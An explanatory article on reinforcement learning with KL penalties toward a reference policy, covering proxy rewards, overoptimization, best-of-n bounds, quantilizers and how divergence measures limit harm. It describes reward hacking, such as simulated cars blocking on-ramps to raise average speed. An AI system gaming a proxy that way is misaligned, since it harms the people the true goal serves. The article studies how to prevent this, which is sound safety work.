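# Exceeding a reference policy safely through iterated trust regions

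## Reference policies and the penalty for leaving them

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the software running it samples a response from those probabilities. Training makes responses with a high reward, a numerical score, more likely. Most developers who train language models this way also penalize the new policy for departing from an older one, called the reference policy or anchor.

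The penalty keeps the model's behavior close to something people already know, which also limits how much better than the anchor the model can become. Iterated trust regions are a way around that limit. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the anchor that training is allowed to reach them in one step. The developer improves the policy a little inside that region, makes the improved policy the new anchor, and repeats. It is hard to know whether a series of individually safe steps will end at a safe policy.

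### True and proxy rewards

The true reward is what the designers want. They can rarely write it down, so they train on a proxy reward, an imperfect score that stands in for it. For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, but cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway flowed freely, which raised the average speed, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward (negative total commute time, in thousands) fell from −2.28 for a policy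 modeled on human driving to −57.38.

Human drivers hardly ever stop forever on an on-ramp, so ordinary traffic would not have exposed the flaw. Laidlaw and colleagues build on this observation by defining a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that results in a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

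*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case in which maximizing a proxy makes a model's responses worse. The model gives three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy is a decent guide to the model's usual output, since it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third rarely appears. But a policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the third response, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40.

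Overoptimization is the stretch of training in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. Researchers have since traced this pattern in language models.

### What serves as an anchor

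The anchor can be a human demonstrator, whose habits define how likely each action is. Developers can't observe those probabilities directly, so in practice they use a model that imitates people. Examples include the human-like driving policy in the traffic simulator and a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict mostly human-written text.

For chat models, the anchor for reinforcement learning is usually a pretrained model that has been fine-tuned on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes this fine-tuning as the first of three steps. The second step trains a reward model, and the third runs reinforcement learning against it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve as the anchor.

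The choice of anchor matters because it indicates where the reward model's scores can be trusted. If the reward model was trained on responses like the anchor's, its scores are meaningful for such responses. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) justifies the penalty on this basis, since without it the policy can drift to gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

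### Measuring departure with KL divergence

A penalty for departing needs a measure of distance, and the standard one is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response from the new policy, divide the new policy's probability for it by the anchor's, and take the logarithm. The average of that number over the new policy's responses is the divergence:

KL(new || anchor) = Σ new(y) · log[new(y) / anchor(y)]

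Suppose the anchor answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and the new policy gives each answer half the time. "Yes" has become rarer, which contributes log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59, and "no" has become five times as common, which contributes log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. Weighting each term by the new policy's probability of one half gives a total of 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

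KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies changes the value (here to 0.37). The order matters for safety. A policy that always answers "yes" is 0.11 nats from this anchor, while one that always answers "no" is 2.30 nats away. Dropping something the anchor sometimes does therefore adds little divergence, but making a habit of something the anchor rarely does adds a lot. If the anchor never does it, the divergence is infinite.

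Developers estimate the quantity by sampling a response from the new policy, computing the log-probability each model gives it, and taking the difference. Lambert describes this kind of penalty as the most popular way, as of 2026, to keep training on human feedback from going too far.

### The penalized objective and its solution

Training then maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(new || anchor)

where β is the penalty coefficient. A larger β holds the policy closer to the anchor. The experimenters in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with their larger reward models. Such numbers mean little by themselves, since only the ratio of reward to β affects the result: doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

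The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt, write r(y) for the reward of response y, and define a target policy

target(y) = anchor(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of anchor(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log[target(y)/anchor(y)] + β · log Z

Now put this expression in place of the reward in the objective. The anchor cancels, and what remains is

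β · log Z − β · KL(new || target)

The first term does not depend on the new policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies coincide, so the target is the objective's only maximizer. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

The target distribution is the anchor's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then renormalized. A response with zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Zhao points out that exact zeros are uncommon in language models, although the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. Nobody computes the normalizing constant Z for a real model, because there are far too many responses to sum over. Training algorithms approach the target by sampling, and may stop well short of it.

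This example applies the formula to three responses. A is an ordinary answer with anchor probability 0.90, B is a better answer with probability 0.09, and C is a bad answer with probability 0.01 that the reward model happens to score highly. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying these by the anchor probabilities gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, which sum to 1.219. Dividing each product by that sum gives the row for β = 1 below.

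| β | A | B | C | KL from anchor (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (anchor) | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 3.67 | 1.81 | −0.70 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises at first and then collapses, a small example of overoptimization. Over all β, the true reward peaks at about 0.14, near β = 0.8. A policy that always gave B would earn 1, but no β comes close to that, because loosening the penalty raises the probability of C faster than that of B.

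### The anchor as a prior

The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with the anchor as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this resemblance best explains why the penalty works. The match is exact if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, because the target is then the anchor's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

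Under this interpretation, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. At β = 0.5, the formula squares the probability that a text is inoffensive, as if two independent judges had each given that probability. In the bottom row of the table, every score counts four times, including the mistaken one.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to argue against plain reward maximization. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so it is a separate problem from a flawed proxy. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation, where a single best output might seem enough, because it lets people measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most likely output is often poor. They also point to methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement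 learning and work about as well, which suggests to them that staying near a sensible distribution accounts for the success.

That is a good argument for having an anchor, but a weaker argument for safety, since updating on bad evidence gives a bad posterior. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given and that their Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) later extends this view to training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct.

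### Limits on each update

Another kind of limit applies to each of the many small updates that make up training. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) set a hard cap on the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the widely used PPO, replaced the cap with simpler methods, one of which clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that pushing it outside a set range brings no further gain in the training objective.

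These limits exist because the algorithm learns from responses generated by a slightly older policy, and those responses become a poor guide once the current policy has moved far from it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) removed a penalty of this sort from GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Without it, errors grew during training on tasks where the reward came rarely and only at the end.

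Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total distance traveled, so after ten thousand small updates the policy can be almost anywhere. A penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model does restrain the total, and it keeps acting after the updates have become tiny. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes magnetic mirror descent, a method for games with hidden information that combines both terms in one formula. One KL term ties the policy to a fixed "magnet" policy and the other ties it to the previous iterate. Once the policy stops changing, the second term is zero, but the first still pulls the policy toward the magnet. With a fixed magnet, the method therefore settles at an equilibrium where players keep making some mistakes, not at the exact solution of the game.

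Many training runs both clip each update and penalize KL divergence from a reference model. The first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did this with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

The same terms can describe a fixed reference or a moving one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a single symbol for a reference that may be the previous policy, the initial fine-tuned model or some other prior. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) penalizes divergence from whichever checkpoint generated the data. The closed-form solution is the same, with that checkpoint as the reference. But because this reference changes during training, the penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near human behavior.

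### Tight anchors, loose anchors and moving ones

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that unless a fixed reference policy or the proxy reward is already good, staying close to the reference limits performance, while lowering the penalty weight β lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors.

The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show both outcomes. In the traffic simulator, the best KL penalty they tried raised the true reward from −2.28 to −1.33, most of the way to the −0.93 reached by training directly on the true reward. In a simulated epidemic, where the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost, the penalty only prevented damage. Training without it lowered the true reward from −12.26 to −29.57. The best KL penalty gave −12.20, no real improvement on the reference policy, while training on the true reward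 reached −2.65. Other measures of distance did somewhat better, so anchoring to the reference policy does not explain the whole gap.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can keep a strong penalty and still reach the best achievable reward if training repeatedly resets the reference to the latest policy. But the theory assumes that the reward is correct. In the example of A, B and C, resetting the reference while keeping the same scores would still move the policy to C, but in stages.

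In the full procedure, a developer chooses an anchor and a measure of distance, takes one step, and moves the anchor to the improved policy. The developer then updates the supervision to fit the new policy's behavior and tests the result before taking another step.

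## How much a policy can gain while its anchor stays fixed

A developer deciding whether to train further or move the anchor needs to know how much more reward the policy can gain with the current anchor. The gain is the new policy's average reward minus the anchor's, and it depends on how widely rewards vary among the anchor's responses. Changing the responses' probabilities achieves little if they all score about the same, but if some score far above average, a small shift toward those raises the average reward a lot. The results below hold for any reward, including a flawed proxy.

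### The square-root bound

A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its tails under the anchor are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The exact condition is that, for every number t,

log E[exp(t · (r − mean of r))] ≤ t²σ²/2

where r is the reward of a response drawn from the anchor. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that every policy then satisfies

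gain ≤ √(2σ² · KL(new || anchor))

The algebra of the penalized objective gives a quick proof. That objective equals β · log Z minus a term that is never negative, so expected reward minus β · KL is at most β · log Z. Subtract the anchor's mean reward from every score, so that expected reward becomes the gain. Setting t = 1/β in the sub-Gaussian condition gives β · log Z ≤ σ²/(2β), and therefore

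gain ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β. The right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2 · KL), where it equals the square-root bound.

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. A gain of one σ requires at least 0.5 nats, two σ requires 2 nats, and three σ requires 4.5 nats. As Mroueh points out, no training algorithm can beat this limit, but an anchor whose rewards have heavier tails can raise it. For one such class, sub-gamma rewards, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

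Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that if rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, the bound on the gain becomes R · √(KL/2). For example, if the reward is pass/fail and the anchor passes half the time, the bound implies that a policy that passes 90% of the time must have a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats from the anchor. The exact minimum is 0.37 nats.

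### The exact gain at the penalized optimum

For the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula that needs no assumption about tails. It follows from the expression for the reward in terms of the target policy:

r(y) = β · log[target(y)/anchor(y)] + β · log Z

Average both sides over the target's responses, and the target's expected reward is β · KL(target || anchor) + β · log Z. Average over the anchor's responses instead, and the anchor's expected reward is −β · KL(anchor || target) + β · log Z. Subtracting the second from the first gives

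gain = β · [KL(target || anchor) + KL(anchor || target)]

In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.12 and 0.09 nats. Their sum, 0.21, equals the rise in proxy reward from 0.11 to 0.32.

Normally distributed rewards provide a check on both results. If rewards under the anchor have standard deviation σ, multiplying the probabilities by exp(r/β) leaves the spread of the distribution unchanged and raises its mean by σ²/β, which is the gain. Each of the two divergences is σ²/(2β²), so the exact formula gives β · 2 · σ²/(2β²) = σ²/β. The square-root bound gives √(2σ² · σ²/(2β²)), which is also σ²/β. The penalized optimum reaches the bound in this case, so tightening it would require knowing more about the rewards than σ.

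### Estimating the gain before training

Both formulas involve a policy that exists only after training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid needing that policy by reweighting samples from the anchor. The developer draws many responses to a prompt, gives each a score r, and weights it by exp(r/β) divided by the sample average of exp(r/β). The weighted average score minus the plain average estimates the gain. The weighted average score divided by β, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), estimates the KL divergence. Repeating the calculation for different values of β traces the best possible gain at each divergence.

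The same weights can be applied to a second score. If people rate the sampled responses, the developer can estimate, without any training, how optimizing the proxy would change those ratings.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and on answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. The estimate of the gain usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt. It needed more samples when β was small, because a few high-scoring samples then receive most of the weight. The method also leaves out responses that were never sampled, so the estimated average reward cannot exceed the best score in the sample, and the estimated divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the sample size, which is 6.9 nats for a thousand responses.

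They then compared real algorithms with the estimated limit. Best-of-n sampling came close to it throughout. PPO, GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model) fell well short at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search over settings. A stalled training run is therefore weak evidence that no further gain is possible with the current anchor, because the algorithm may be inefficient.

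### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the anchor and returns the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, but it still defines a policy with a measurable divergence from the anchor.

To compute it, let u be the fraction of the anchor's responses that score below a given response. For one random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

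∫₀¹ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, so the square-root bound allows a gain of 1.92σ. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 averages about 1.77σ above the mean.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Square-root bound | Actual gain, normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
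| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ |

Going from 16 samples to 10,000 multiplies the work by 625 and little more than doubles the gain.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is an anchor with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Even a policy that always gives the better one is only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the anchor, while the formula grows without bound as n increases.

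The formula overstates the divergence when the anchor produces duplicate responses, because duplicates don't move the policy any further. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the anchor's most likely response. The formula is nearly exact at ordinary values of n for a long essay, because any exact text is so improbable, but it can be far off for a yes-or-no question.

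### The cost of rare good responses

If the anchor gives the best response with probability p, a policy that always gives that response is log(1/p) nats from the anchor. This distance is 2.3 nats when p is one in ten and 13.8 nats when p is one in a million.

A KL penalty does not necessarily rule out a response that the reference policy gives with probability one in a million. If all other responses earn the same lower reward, the penalized optimum gives the rare response half the time once its reward is 13.8β higher, which is a lead of 0.69 when β = 0.05. But training relies on sampled responses, and it would take about 693,000 samples from the reference policy to have an even chance of seeing the rare response at least once.

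Coverage is how readily a policy produces the best responses. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) reports a theorem by Foster and colleagues that relates the anchor's coverage to the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy. In the worst case, that number is at least proportional to the smaller of two quantities: the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a response to the anchor's, and exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward. In the one-in-a-million case, with R = 1 and β = 0.05, the ratio is 500,000 and the exponential is 485 million, so the ratio sets the bound. Unless the problem has some structure that makes the search easier, a developer whose anchor has poor coverage needs more samples.

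### Whether training exceeds the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model abilities that its base model, the pretrained model it starts from, lacks. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ.

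*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on rewards from automatic checks of the final answer. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On one competition set, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions increased the share of problems it solved at every number of attempts.

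This pattern appears even without a KL penalty. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out when they compared training algorithms, and every algorithm's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. The starting model constrains training without a penalty because the algorithm can only reinforce answers that it samples.

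One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that a base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, and proposes counting an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 problems that their base model rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

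Totals can also hide gains on individual problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed each problem through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder benchmarks. A method they built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On their other three benchmarks, the improvement was at most 0.4 points. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a 1-in-256 chance of success per attempt fails all 256 about 37% of the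 time.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and divided each one's improvement into three parts. Finishing is answering before the token limit, and reliability is being right when the model finishes. Reach counts success on problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse. Under tight token limits, finishing made up 82% of the change. Where the base model already had enough room, most of the improvement was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of those wins held up to resampling or a reading of the solution. Failing eight attempts is an easy standard for calling a problem new, so this low figure supports Yue and colleagues.

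In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage by training models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that began with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that began at 0.5% never learned. But they report that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward, such as credit for partial matches, can teach behavior that the base model almost never shows. Partial credit lets the model learn through a series of likelier steps instead of first having to produce the full behavior by chance.

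Something similar can happen without partial credit when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable problems improves the individual steps, which lets the model complete longer chains of reasoning. For example, a base model that can already do each of 20 steps, but only half the time, completes the chain about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, it completes the chain 12% of the time.

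Studies of the models' internals have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The studies measured different things, so both could be right.

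The limit also depends on what information the policy receives. Yuan and Xie trained a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, showing it either the history of its moves or the current state of the puzzle. It solved 76.1% of Sokoban puzzles and 75.0% of Futoshiki puzzles when shown the current state, compared with 2.5% and 0.2% when shown the history.

These experiments suggest that training on final answers alone mostly makes a base model's good answers more frequent. Adding new abilities seems to require partial credit, practice on easier problems or a better representation of the task. The comparisons used open models of at most 32 billion parameters. Much longer training that also resets the anchor is a separate case.

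### Human-anchored search in games

A policy can still improve a great deal by making good choices more often. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started with networks that imitate human players in chess, Go and the seven-player strategy game Diplomacy. At each turn, a search weighed a move's expected result against a penalty for departing from the imitation network, which stayed fixed.

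In chess and Go, a moderate penalty made the program stronger and more human-like. For chess players rated around 1900, the network alone predicted 53.2% of moves, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. In Go, the figure rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the network alone while predicting human moves better than it did. The standard search algorithm for these games implicitly penalizes KL(anchor || new), the reverse of the usual direction, but Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical.

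A new algorithm for Diplomacy penalizes KL(new || anchor). With a coefficient of 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With a coefficient of 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. Diplomacy rewards cooperation, so a player gains from expecting the others to behave as humans do.

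The pass/fail calculation helps explain why the fixed anchor left so much room for improvement. An imitation network playing a copy of itself wins about half of the decisive games, so winning play is common under the anchor. Raising that win rate from 50% to 90% requires departing from the anchor by at least 0.37 nats over a whole game, or less than 0.01 nats per move in a 40-move game. A real search departs further than this minimum, but it does not need to find responses anywhere near as rare as one in a million. It also has an estimate of how good each position is, which helps it choose among moves a human might play.

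Jacob and colleagues measured strength against imitation networks and other programs, not against people. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, learned without a human anchor.

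## Choosing an anchor and a measure of distance that limit harm

An anchor limits how much reward a policy can gain in one step. In return, it should limit how much harm the policy can do, but whether it does depends on how the anchor behaves and how the developer measures distance from it. Under some measures, a policy can take a disastrous action millions of times more often than the anchor does and still count as close.

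### Quantilizers

The simplest guarantee comes from the quantilizer, an agent that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015. It ranks the anchor's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best 10% of what the anchor would do. With q = 1 it imitates the anchor, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the anchor might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose objective ignores market crashes. If human traders rarely take actions that cause crashes, a quantilizer that samples from human trades will rarely take them too.

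The guarantee follows from the definition. An action in the top fraction has probability anchor(a)/q, an action below the cutoff has probability zero, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets something in between. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the anchor. Now let cost(a) be any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, measured so that it is never negative. Then

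expected cost = Σ quantilizer(a) · cost(a) ≤ Σ [anchor(a)/q] · cost(a) = (anchor's expected cost)/q

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the anchor's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The developer only needs to know that the anchor rarely causes the harm, not what the harm is.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can only return a response that appears among its n samples, so its probability of returning any given response is at most n times that response's probability under the anchor. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer therefore have the same tenfold limit. If rewards under the anchor are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, best-of-10 averages 1.54σ above the anchor's mean, and the quantilizer averages 1.75σ above it.

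No policy earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer while keeping expected cost within 1/q times the anchor's for every possible cost function. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the anchor does, a cost that fell only on that action would break the limit. Every action's probability must therefore stay at or below anchor(a)/q. The quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under these caps because it fills them in order, starting with the action with the highest proxy reward, until the probabilities add up to one.

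### Hidden benefits and experimental results

The proof assumes that the proxy overlooks harms but never benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxes this assumption. Call the part of the true reward that the proxy misses the hidden reward. Suppose it averages at least −k under the anchor and never exceeds c for any action. Then a quantilizer's true reward is at least

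its proxy reward − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

When q = 0.1 and k = 0.1, the quantilizer's average hidden harm is at most 1 if c = 0, but it can reach 10 if c = 1. In the second case, the lower 90% of the anchor's actions might each have a hidden benefit of 1, which would almost cancel an average hidden harm of 10 in the top tenth. The quantilizer samples only from the top tenth, so it would get the harm without the offsetting benefit.

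If hidden harms and benefits both have no limit, only exact imitation of the anchor has any guarantee. If benefits have no limit but harms do, either imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, a related weakness of the original proposal that MIRI acknowledges. They also do badly in repeated games, where the factor of 1/q can apply again at every step.

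Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which can score points indefinitely. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts at each task. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate only the top fraction of these attempts, ranked by proxy reward.

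Plain reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three environments, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than it did in each. But they clearly beat simple imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In the other two environments they did somewhat worse than imitation, so the developer would have done better to ignore the proxy. The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the hidden reward there is never positive. One possible reason for the weak results is a lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

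*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, argues that weaker optimization in general is unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance. It predicts a significant loss because the restriction applies to all of an agent's planning, not just to the places where the proxy is wrong.

### Comparing measures on a rare event

Most developers limit KL divergence rather than the ratio of new to old probabilities. The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose the anchor takes some disastrous action with probability 10⁻⁹. If the new policy can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was under the anchor, it takes the disastrous action with probability at most 10⁻⁸.

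A KL limit is far weaker here. Raising the probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1%, while scaling down everything else equally, gives a divergence of

0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log(0.99) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats

The disaster has become ten million times more likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 16 nats, and the average gives those 16 nats a weight of just 1%. An anchor even less likely to cause the disaster hardly helps. If the anchor's probability were 10⁻¹², the same KL limit would still allow a disaster probability of about 0.7%.

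The table below compares four measures. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. Chi-squared divergence is the average of new(a)/anchor(a) − 1 over actions drawn from the new policy, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Each limit in the table is just high enough to permit a 0.1-quantilizer, which makes the limits comparable. For each limit, the table gives the highest possible probability of disaster for any policy within it.

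| Measure | Value for a 0.1-quantilizer | Highest disaster probability at that value | Value that allows a 1% disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio, new/anchor | 10 | 0.000001% | 10,000,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.0095% | 100,000 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2.30 | 13% | 0.15 |
| Total variation | 0.9 | 90% | 0.01 |

Total variation is the weakest of the four. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that when a developer caps it, the best policy under the cap makes an action more likely only if that action maximizes the proxy. This holds even if the anchor is perfectly trustworthy. Moving 1% of probability adds the same distance whichever action receives it, so the best policy moves it all to the action with the highest score. A cap on KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the anchor.

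A KL penalty can still imply a limit on the ratio of an action's new probability to its reference probability. The exact solution to the penalized objective weights each action's reference probability by exp(reward/β), so if the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, no action becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. A tenfold limit requires β to be at least R/log 10, or about 0.43R. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 485 million, which is too high to offer practical protection. The bound applies only to the exact solution, and a trained policy may differ from it.

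A ratio limit is harder to check than a limit on KL divergence. The developer can estimate KL divergence by averaging over a modest number of samples, but the largest ratio might belong to a response that no sample contains. Quantilizing and best-of-n avoid this problem because their sampling procedures enforce the limit.

### Chi-squared divergence and the states a policy reaches

Chi-squared divergence has a direct connection to reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have correlation r under the anchor. Measure the gain in each reward in units of its standard deviation under the anchor. They prove that

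true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the anchor.

To see why, we can write the proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error. Under the anchor, this error has mean zero and standard deviation one and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy's proxy gain is then r times its true gain plus √(1 − r²) times its average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error is at most √χ². Rearranging gives the bound.

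For example, a 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9, and its proxy gain is 1.75 standard deviations if the proxy is normally distributed. With r = 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.50 standard deviations. With r = 0.8, the bound is slightly below zero, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. The bound is conservative because it allows for errors concentrated where the policy moves. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the true gain would be 1.58 standard deviations with r = 0.9 and 1.40 with r = 0.8.

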